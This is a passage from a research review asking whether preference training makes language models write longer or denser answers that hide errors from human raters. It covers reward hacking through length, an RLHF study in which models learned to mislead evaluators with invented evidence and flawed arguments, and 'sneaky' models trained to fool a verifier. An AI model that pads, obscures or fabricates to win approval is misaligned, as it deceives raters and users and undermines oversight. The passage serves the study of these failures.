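*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) bears more directly on the worry about hidden errors. In its comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety. This pattern would appear if evaluators missed dangerous errors in long answers, but also if they noticed a fault and forgave it because the rest of the answer was thorough, or if they valued a confident tone more than caution.

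Even if length helps wrong answers more than right ones, it may not be because length hides errors. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, which are also the ones raters are least able to check. On those questions, raters may treat length as a sign of quality, even if they would have missed the error in a short answer too. They would then favor longer answers more often when the answers are wrong, even though the extra length hid no errors.

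## What training does to answer length

When judges favour longer answers, training a model on their preferences usually makes its answers longer, though some models' answers get shorter. If longer answers win because they hide errors, training should also lengthen wrong answers more than right ones. Researchers have found that pattern, but mainly in training where a program checked the answers, so the extra length could not have come from fooling a rater.

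### How much of the reward is for length

Before 2023, researchers had noticed that RLHF lengthens answers but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues studied this more closely, using seven-billion-parameter models in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes ranked answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, prompted to make one worse.

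They sorted the policy's answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated how much the average reward in each bucket changed from before training to after. The non-length reward gain is the average of these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket.

Suppose training raises the average score of short answers from 1.0 to 1.1 and that of long answers from 2.0 to 2.1. If the share of long answers also grows from 10% to 90%, the average reward rises from 1.1 to 2.0. Of that 0.9 increase, 0.8 comes from the shift to long answers and only 0.1 from better scores at a given length, so the non-length share is 11%.

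| Setting | Average tokens before and after PPO | Non-length share of the reward gain |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable because PPO lengthened answers so much that few length buckets held many answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack's answers began close to the maximum length, which left less reward to gain by lengthening them. The method also attributes to length any reward gained from content that makes an answer longer, including an extra fact that a reader would want.

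### A reward that ignores the content

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5 and a 156-token answer scored 1, regardless of content. Simulated raters built from OpenAI's language models compared the policies trained on this score with the starting models.

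| Setting | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward | Win rate of the longest of eight starting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in every setting. But the simulated raters judged more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged the policy from padding its answers with repetition. Without that penalty, the WebGPT policy averaged 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%.

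A formula that doesn't depend on an answer's content can't favour well-hidden errors over obvious ones. So a policy can match the win rates of RLHF even when training doesn't select for hidden errors. The simulated raters may still have missed errors in the longer answers they chose, but we can't tell from these win rates.

In two of the published examples, the text added after training contained errors. One user asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model gave a single sentence about muscle memory. The answer after PPO was worse. It was several times longer and falsely claimed that most adults find it uncomfortable or even painful to move in their sleep. Another question asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate. The starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but wrongly explained that a magnetic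 force between the two metals would push them apart.

### Balancing the data

If answers grow longer because the preference data favors longer answers, balancing the data should stop the growth. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at every length difference, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one, then trained new reward models. The correlations below are between length and reward for eight answers to the same prompt.

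| Setting | Accuracy before and after balancing | Correlation with length before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% and 52.6% | 0.72 and −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% and 61.9% | 0.55 and −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% and 73.1% | 0.67 and 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 55.7% on the original pairs, so part of the original model's accuracy came from favoring longer answers.

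Balancing worked much better on Stack. The policy trained with the balanced reward wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 at the start of training, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the reward remained closely correlated with length, perhaps because a few easy examples can teach a reward model to rely on length. When Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during training, the reward models had low confidence on most of them. On the high-confidence pairs, the models nearly always scored the longer answer higher, including on most of the high-confidence pairs they got wrong.

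PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. In a separate run, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, and PPO with that reward did not make answers longer. The reward model's scores fell slightly with length, probably because refusals are both short and safe.

### Longer answers from DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found much the same growth in length. They trained small models on HH-RLHF dialogues and on ratings of Reddit post summaries. In both datasets, the preferred answers were only three or four tokens longer on average than the rejected ones, yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

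In one dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. More training only made answers longer and moved the policy further from where it started.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues used the fact that a DPO policy contains an implicit reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

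An answer's implicit reward is high if training has made the answer much more probable than it was under the reference model. This reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the rating data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. An auditor who checked only the rating data would therefore have found almost no length bias.

This also limits how much of the growth in length obfuscation could explain. DPO here used a fixed set of rated answers, and many of the trained policy's answers were longer than nearly all of them. Raters never saw the policy's answers, so they can't have missed errors in them. They may have missed errors in the longer answers they did see, and training may then have pushed the resulting preference for length too far, but the final lengths reflect extrapolation as well as the raters' judgment.

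The training loss may also make answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO reacts more strongly to pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, which are calculated by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens, so the probability of a long answer can change more. Even so, DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did in Singhal and colleagues' three settings. On WebGPT, for instance, answers went from 100 tokens to 164 after DPO, compared with 230 after PPO.

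### Newer models

Models still learn to write longer answers when this raises their reward. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a chatbot for a company's internal use, DPO raised the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a Russian benchmark from 1,388 tokens to 2,064. GRPO also led to longer answers, which the reward model favored, unless the developers restrained it. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports longer answers after DPO on the MultiPref dataset. A training method that targets disagreement among raters did not shorten the answers there, because the raters agreed in preferring longer ones.

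Checklists can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that give credit for each checklist item an answer satisfies. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length made essentially no difference to items that required something to be absent. A policy trained on such a reward can score higher by including more content, even if the judge catches every mistake.

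Preference data can favour longer answers even when no rater has read them. Developers now build some of this data by taking answers from a stronger and a weaker model and labelling the stronger model's answer as preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that, with such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, a policy could learn to tell the preferred answer from the other by length alone. In the unfiltered data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs built this way, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model.

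Changing only the preference labels used in training can change the length of a model's answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels that always marked the larger model's answer as better. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer.

DPO can also shorten answers while improving them. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), it cut one model's answers on a standard test from 1,254 tokens to 921, while the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. A second model's answers went from 580 tokens to 533, and it also won more often. The second link in the argument for obfuscation therefore depends on the reward and the data, because training passes on a preference for length but RLHF and DPO do not always create one.

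Commercial models have become much wordier over the same period, but this is poor evidence about raters. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers often train reasoning models on problems that a program can check, so output may be growing fastest in the models that ratings influence least.

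### Wrong answers are longer

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared right and wrong answers on six mathematics benchmarks and found that longer answers were more often wrong. Some had been cut off at the length limit, but the pattern also held for complete answers.

Differences in question difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model writes 200 words on every easy question and gets 90% of them right, and 600 words on every hard question and gets 30% right. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its right answers average 300 words and its wrong ones 550, even though right and wrong answers to the same question are equally long.

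Changes in average length during training can mislead in the same way. If the model starts writing 900 words instead of 600 on hard questions and nothing else changes, right answers grow by 75 words on average and wrong ones by about 260. The average wrong answer can also get longer when no individual answer does. If the model instead learns to get every easy question right, all its remaining errors are on hard questions, so the average wrong answer goes from 550 words to 600.

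*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that length can itself cause errors in open-ended answers, because each additional claim might be false. If every claim has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with thirty has a 45% chance. Long answers would then contain errors more often even if readers found every error.

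Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report separate lengths for right and wrong answers, so their experiments can't show whether ratings lengthen wrong answers more than right ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports them separately for a model trained with GRPO. The model's wrong answers averaged 281 tokens early in training and 295 later, while its right answers stayed at 212. The test had only 100 school mathematics problems, and the model got only some of them wrong, so a 14-token difference is weak evidence that wrong answers grew longer.

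### Writing more when unsure

A model may also write more because it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation. They define it as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information, despite being told to be concise.

Researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers had at most three words. The prompt asked for a single phrase if possible, and any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose. Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 13.6% of its answers. GPT-4o averaged 29.4% and reached 50.4% on questions about books and film scripts.

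The study measured accuracy by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Recall favours long answers because they have more chances to include the right words, but verbose answers still scored 12 percentage points lower on average. The gap was largest on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, where it averaged 20 points across models and reached 27.6 for Llama 3 70B. Verbose answers scored higher in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and question set.

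Some of these answers avoid committing to a specific answer. One model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large, when the answer was 3,029. Another was asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear and listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes. A lenient rater might accept either reply, but both take only a moment to read, so any benefit comes from vagueness or hedging, not from making the answer slow to check.

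Verbose answers also came with more uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang estimated uncertainty from the probabilities that open models gave to their own words, and from how much a closed model's repeated answers varied. They suggest that uncertainty lengthens answers because a model with no clearly most likely first word tends to pick a safe one that carries little information, such as a word from the question. Such a word usually can't end a sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

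This pattern could arise without raters. The tests used finished models, so they don't show whether RLHF created or strengthened it. They also compare answers to different questions, and the questions that make a model unsure are probably harder, which may itself call for longer answers. The finding still matters for obfuscation because it points to a sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, which Perez-Richet and Prady's bad senders had but a policy might seem to lack. If raters approve hedged or padded wrong answers more often than plain wrong ones, training could teach a policy to write more when it is unsure, without teaching it to pad every answer.

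### Longer wrong answers from a flaw in the loss

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that GRPO can lengthen wrong answers because of how it averages over tokens. For each question, the policy writes $G$ answers. Leaving out a term that limits the size of each update, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

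The flaw in this formula is the division by $|o_i|$, the number of tokens in answer $i$. $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old one. The advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, is positive for answers whose reward is above the group's average and negative for those below it.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 400, each token gets a penalty of 1/100 (0.01) in the short one and 1/400 (0.0025) in the long one, so training discourages the long one only a quarter as strongly per token. For right answers the signs reverse, and the short one gets the stronger encouragement. A policy trained this way should become brief when it is right and wordy when it is wrong,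 which is very close to the pattern expected from obfuscation, even though the only judge is a program that checks the final result.

Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of by length, so every token in the two wrong answers gets the same penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both methods. Answers lengthened at first under both as the model improved, but under GRPO they kept lengthening even when the improvement slowed. On five mathematics tests, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on right and wrong answers together gave longer output than training on right answers alone.

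Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it. One of these was in TRL, the software library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the flaw may have affected their results. But it can't explain them all. Their harmlessness reward did not lengthen answers, and their balanced Stack reward shortened them. DPO's loss doesn't divide by length either, yet Park and colleagues still saw answers double in length.

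Rewards computed by a program can also change answer length for other reasons. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained the same model on different sets of problems, and its answers grew longer with one set and much shorter with another. If longer attempts are correct more often on a given set, an accurate reward will favour them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, before and after training, would remove the effect of question difficulty. To distinguish obfuscation from the flaw in GRPO, or from a model's tendency to write more when it is unsure, researchers would also need to vary what the raters know.

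Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, with the same loss. One copy would be trained on ratings from people who judge answers unaided, and the other on ratings from people who also get an answer key showing where each wrong answer goes wrong. Raters with the key would miss few errors, so a model would gain little by hiding them. These raters might still prefer long answers, but that preference should lengthen right answers as well as wrong ones. In the table, "extra growth" is how much more wrong answers lengthen than right answers to the same question.

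| Cause of longer wrong answers | Extra growth in wrong answers? | Does the answer key reduce it? | Does dividing by a constant reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | No | None to reduce | None to reduce |
| The flaw in GRPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing more when unsure, without help from raters | Possibly | No | No |
| Obfuscation | Yes, if something in the drafts marks the wrong ones | Yes | No |

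The answer key would probably also make the policy more accurate, so researchers should compare the two copies on questions that both sometimes get wrong. If a policy cannot distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, obfuscation would lengthen both. The answer key should then reduce the growth in both, though it might do this simply by shifting raters' attention from length to correctness.

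If wrong answers grew more in length than correct ones only when raters judged without help, that could help explain why people made more mistakes after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

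## Whether raters miss more errors in longer or denser answers

Longer explanations make people more confident in AI answers, but researchers have not yet shown that they make people miss more errors. The experiments that compared explanations of different lengths were small or used people who could hardly find the errors at any length. In one experiment, raters accepted wrong answers as right much more often after the models were trained with RLHF, but the experiment did not vary length, and critics dispute its training method.

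### More trust or worse checking

Suppose raters accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers are short. Longer versions could raise the 40% either by winning more trust for every answer or by hiding errors:

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 40% | 60% | 0.71 |
| Long, and raters trust every answer more | 80% | 52% | 48% | 0.71 |
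| Long, and raters find errors less well | 70% | 52% | 48% | 0.63 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The values in the table are based on the assumption that confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

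The error detection rate drops by 12 points whether length makes raters worse at checking or just more willing to accept any answer, so a drop alone can't establish obfuscation. The AUC falls only in the first case, and researchers can't calculate it unless they also show raters correct answers. Higher confidence is even weaker evidence, because a rater who goes from 80% to 85% sure that an answer is correct would have accepted it anyway.

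### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations for the same answers. The 179 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, while others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

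One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The bare reply gave the answer, velocity, and stated how sure the model was. The short explanation added a reason in as few words as possible, and the long one added several sentences about direction, mass and momentum. Bare replies had nine words. Depending on the model, the median was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones.

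People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare replies, and most confident when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not. But the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare replies. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

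Raters seem to trust every answer more when its explanation is longer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a sign of accuracy.

The result can't rule out obfuscation, though, because the participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with. An AUC of 0.57 is already close to guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Padding can't hide an error from someone who would have missed it in a short explanation, but it might hide one from a physicist who checks the sentence about momentum.

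A few words about the model's certainty helped people judge its answers more than a longer explanation did. Steyvers and colleagues compared the certainty expressed in each explanation with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. When they kept only the judgments where the two matched, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' default explanations. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that the model is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right answer.

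### Wrong conclusions at three lengths

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured error detection more directly. They asked 24 people, mostly from professional jobs, to judge 15 outputs that GPT-5 had written for questions from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each output had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight outputs were correct, and in the other seven the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged.

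The table gives estimates from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of output | Wrong outputs recognised as wrong | Correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% (53% to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% (72% to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% (54% to 93%) |

The drop from medium to long outputs is what one would expect if length hid errors, especially since people accepted correct outputs about equally often at both lengths. But length can't be the only factor, because people did worst on the short outputs, where they caught fewer than half of the errors.

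Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length outputs would be easiest to judge, which makes the pattern a little less likely to be luck, but the evidence is still weak. The intervals for medium and long outputs overlap, and they are probably too narrow because the statistical model accounted for differences between questions but not between people. There were seven wrong outputs, just over two per length group, so one tricky question could account for much of the pattern. The researchers also sorted finished outputs by word count instead of writing each one at several lengths, so each length came with different questions.

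Even the longest output had only 150 words, fewer than the long answer about the jacket in the opening example. The errors were also unusual because the analysis was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so a reader could catch the error by comparing the two. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A fuller analysis gives the reader more material that contradicts a wrong conclusion, which might be why medium-length outputs did better than short ones. It would not help a reader find a slip in the seventh of fifteen steps, and the earlier calculation about checking four steps at random predicts that length makes such slips harder to catch.

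### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a trace of their work before they answer, so much longer justifications are now common. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such traces mislead people. They recruited high school graduates to judge the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but usually not enough to solve the problems.

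Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
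| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces made people accept more answers regardless of whether they were correct. Their results support this only for right answers. The full trace, which was the longest text, raised approval of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change approval of wrong ones, so people judged slightly better with it than with no trace. On problems they said they could not solve, people judged 59% of answers correctly with the trace and 47% without it.

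However, each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments. Even if all the judgments were independent, the trace could plausibly lower or raise false approvals by as much as 14 points. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out that traces make raters miss more errors.

The comparison between one-sided and two-sided arguments suggests that the content of an explanation can matter more than its length. The prompts allowed up to 250 words for the one-sided argument and up to 250 words per side for the two-sided version, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided version. The 11-point difference was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between people and between problems. Presumably, the longer version helped because half of it gave reasons for doubt, which padding written to support an answer would not do.

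Participants also reported whether each trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People may have treated a confusing trace as a bad sign, with some reason, which would fit the unravelling argument. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

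If raters distrust text they can't follow, a model trained on their ratings gains nothing from writing visibly dense answers. This would fit with the preference experiments, in which people did not favor jargon. An answer that feels easy to follow but contains an error readers miss would be more dangerous.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning instead of the conclusion. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short description, and had GPT-4V write step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour shown was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning unchanged. In the rest, they either removed a necessary step, made the reasoning contradict itself, or added a detail that was not in the image or description.

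Each of 800 people saw one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The last two columns split the results by whether the model's final verdict matched the scenario's official label.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | When the verdict matched | When it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
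| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

The experiment did not vary length itself, but participants most often missed the error created by shortening the reasoning. Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, a missing step leaves no faulty text for the reader to identify. Some participants may have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to spell out, so the 39.4% figure may understate how many saw it. Even so, a brief justification is not necessarily easy to check.

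People also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the conclusion was wrong, 27% reported an error in reasoning that had none, and when the conclusion was right, nearly half overlooked the contradictions. A rater who finds an answer plausible may therefore check its reasoning less carefully, whatever its length.

The researchers also changed how confident the reasoning sounded by swapping words such as "perhaps" and "definitely", which changed its length by only 1.5 tokens on average. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages appear to include the error-free reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Still, if naturally long answers also sound more certain than naturally short ones, their tone could cause some of the missed errors that a researcher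 attributes to length.

Park and colleagues also asked how much people agreed with the verdict and trusted the system, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Flawed, error missed | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Flawed, error found | 3.30 | 1.99 |

An error that raters don't notice has almost no effect on an answer's rating, so training on those ratings could reward hiding errors. But the link between missed errors and higher ratings may partly run the other way, since raters who already agreed with the verdict may not have looked hard for an error.

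AI judges had similar trouble with missing steps, and their performance depended on the prompt. When asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, a model found 31% of the missing steps. When given definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79%, and its false alarm rate on clean reasoning was 20% in both cases. When told to look for missing premises, it found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The researchers did not test these instructions on people. If the instructions worked as well on people, telling raters what to look for could make up for a good deal of difficulty in the text.

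### Wrong answers after RLHF

Unlike these experiments, the RLHF experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* trained a model to please raters, using a reading task and a programming task.

In the reading task, a model saw a question about a story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the story, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

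The researchers trained two versions of the reading model with PPO. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their work:

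| Task and reward | False approvals | Change in overall approval | Change in evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% to 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% to 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
| Programming | up 18.3 points | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

The false approval figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rise. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, the error detection rate fell from 59% to about 35%.

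The other two columns make it possible to work out where the extra approval went. Let $x$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, $y$ the share that are right and approved, and $c$ the share that are right. Overall approval is $A = x + y$. Evaluators make a mistake when they approve a wrong output or reject a right one, so their error rate is $E = x + (c - y)$. If $c$ stays the same, then

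$$\Delta x = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta y = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

| Task and reward | Extra approval of wrong outputs | Extra approval of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +10.8 points | −4.8 points |
| Reading, general reward | +8.4 points | +1.0 points |
| Programming | +14.4 points | about 0 |

These figures are approximate because accuracy changed slightly. They still fit the last step in the argument for obfuscation, because approval rose mainly for wrong answers, which greater trust alone would not explain.

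The errors were difficult to catch. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained reading model picked out misleading evidence, invented evidence and made subtly flawed arguments about cause and effect. Evaluators also had only three minutes, while the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people at least a quarter of an hour to read. Checking an invented quotation therefore takes a long time because the story is long, and would take just as long if the answer were one sentence.

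That can count as obfuscation, but it doesn't depend on the answer's length or density, because a shorter answer with the same false quotation might mislead just as many people.

### The dispute over the training

Some researchers who had planned to build on this experiment inspected its code and concluded that the training was not normal RLHF. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object that this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training does.

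Most of their criticism concerns the reading task. The training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the model could handle about 4,000. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. In most cases, then, the policy could only guess an answer and argue for it.

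The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without access to the story. They couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so the policy could raise its score only by sounding more convincing. The model was also strongly biased towards one label before RLHF began, choosing the answer labelled B 88.5% of the time. When the critics reran the original training, their models ended up choosing the same letter for nearly every question.

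The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A policy that risks exceeding this limit may learn to write denser code, which would be harder for students to read. The critics thought this might explain part of the rise in false approvals, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the rise.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original set-up, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take longer inputs. They also changed the prompts and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

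The researchers replied that the limits on the reward models were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The lead author added that the human judges in an earlier study of AI debate did not have the full story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, including debates between models and a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. They also objected that the paper does not mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward models had no access to them.

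The critics make the stronger case about what is normal, since a developer who discovered that the reward model was not being given the document in question would fix it. But their rerun doesn't establish that the missing text caused the original result. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the conflict between reward and accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new prompts must have made some of the difference.

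The rerun also involved no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers would have been easier to catch. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, while the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment. The share of all outputs that were both wrong and approved would fall from 23.5% to 21%. The model would be more useful overall, even though its errors had become much harder to spot.

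The dispute also doesn't affect the human evaluation results. The evaluators did have the full story, and they still approved far more wrong answers after training. The experiment is probably best read as showing what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model can tell which answer is right. Developers can usually avoid this problem on reading questions, but they may not be able to on questions at the limits of human knowledge.

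### Denser work without a rater to fool

The programs were less readable after training. This is the experiment's most direct sign that density might hide errors, but it is a poor example of strategic complexity. The reward depended on whether a program passed two tests, and readability doesn't affect test results, so training didn't directly reward code for being hard to follow. Dense code could have raised the reward only indirectly, perhaps by fitting more of a solution under the 384-token limit. In that case, the code became harder to read because of the length limit rather than the raters' habits.

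Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that a model's answers can become harder to follow and check even without training on human ratings. This could happen when they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. A model that isn't rewarded for clarity may leave out steps and explanations that a reader needs.

They then trained models against a small verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately.

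So optimizing answers to fool an automatic checker can also produce errors that people miss. This supports the inference that answers that fool a reward model can also fool a rater. However, the sneaky model was rewarded specifically for being wrong, whereas RLHF rewards any answer that scores well. The experiment also changed whole solutions, so, like the RLHF experiment, it doesn't isolate the effect of length or density.

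### What a direct test would need

The clearest evidence that length itself can cause mistakes comes from the sums experiment, where receivers made more errors when reports were longer. A comparable test with AI answers would start with wrong answers whose errors raters usually catch when the answer is short. Otherwise it would have the same problem as the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones at any length.

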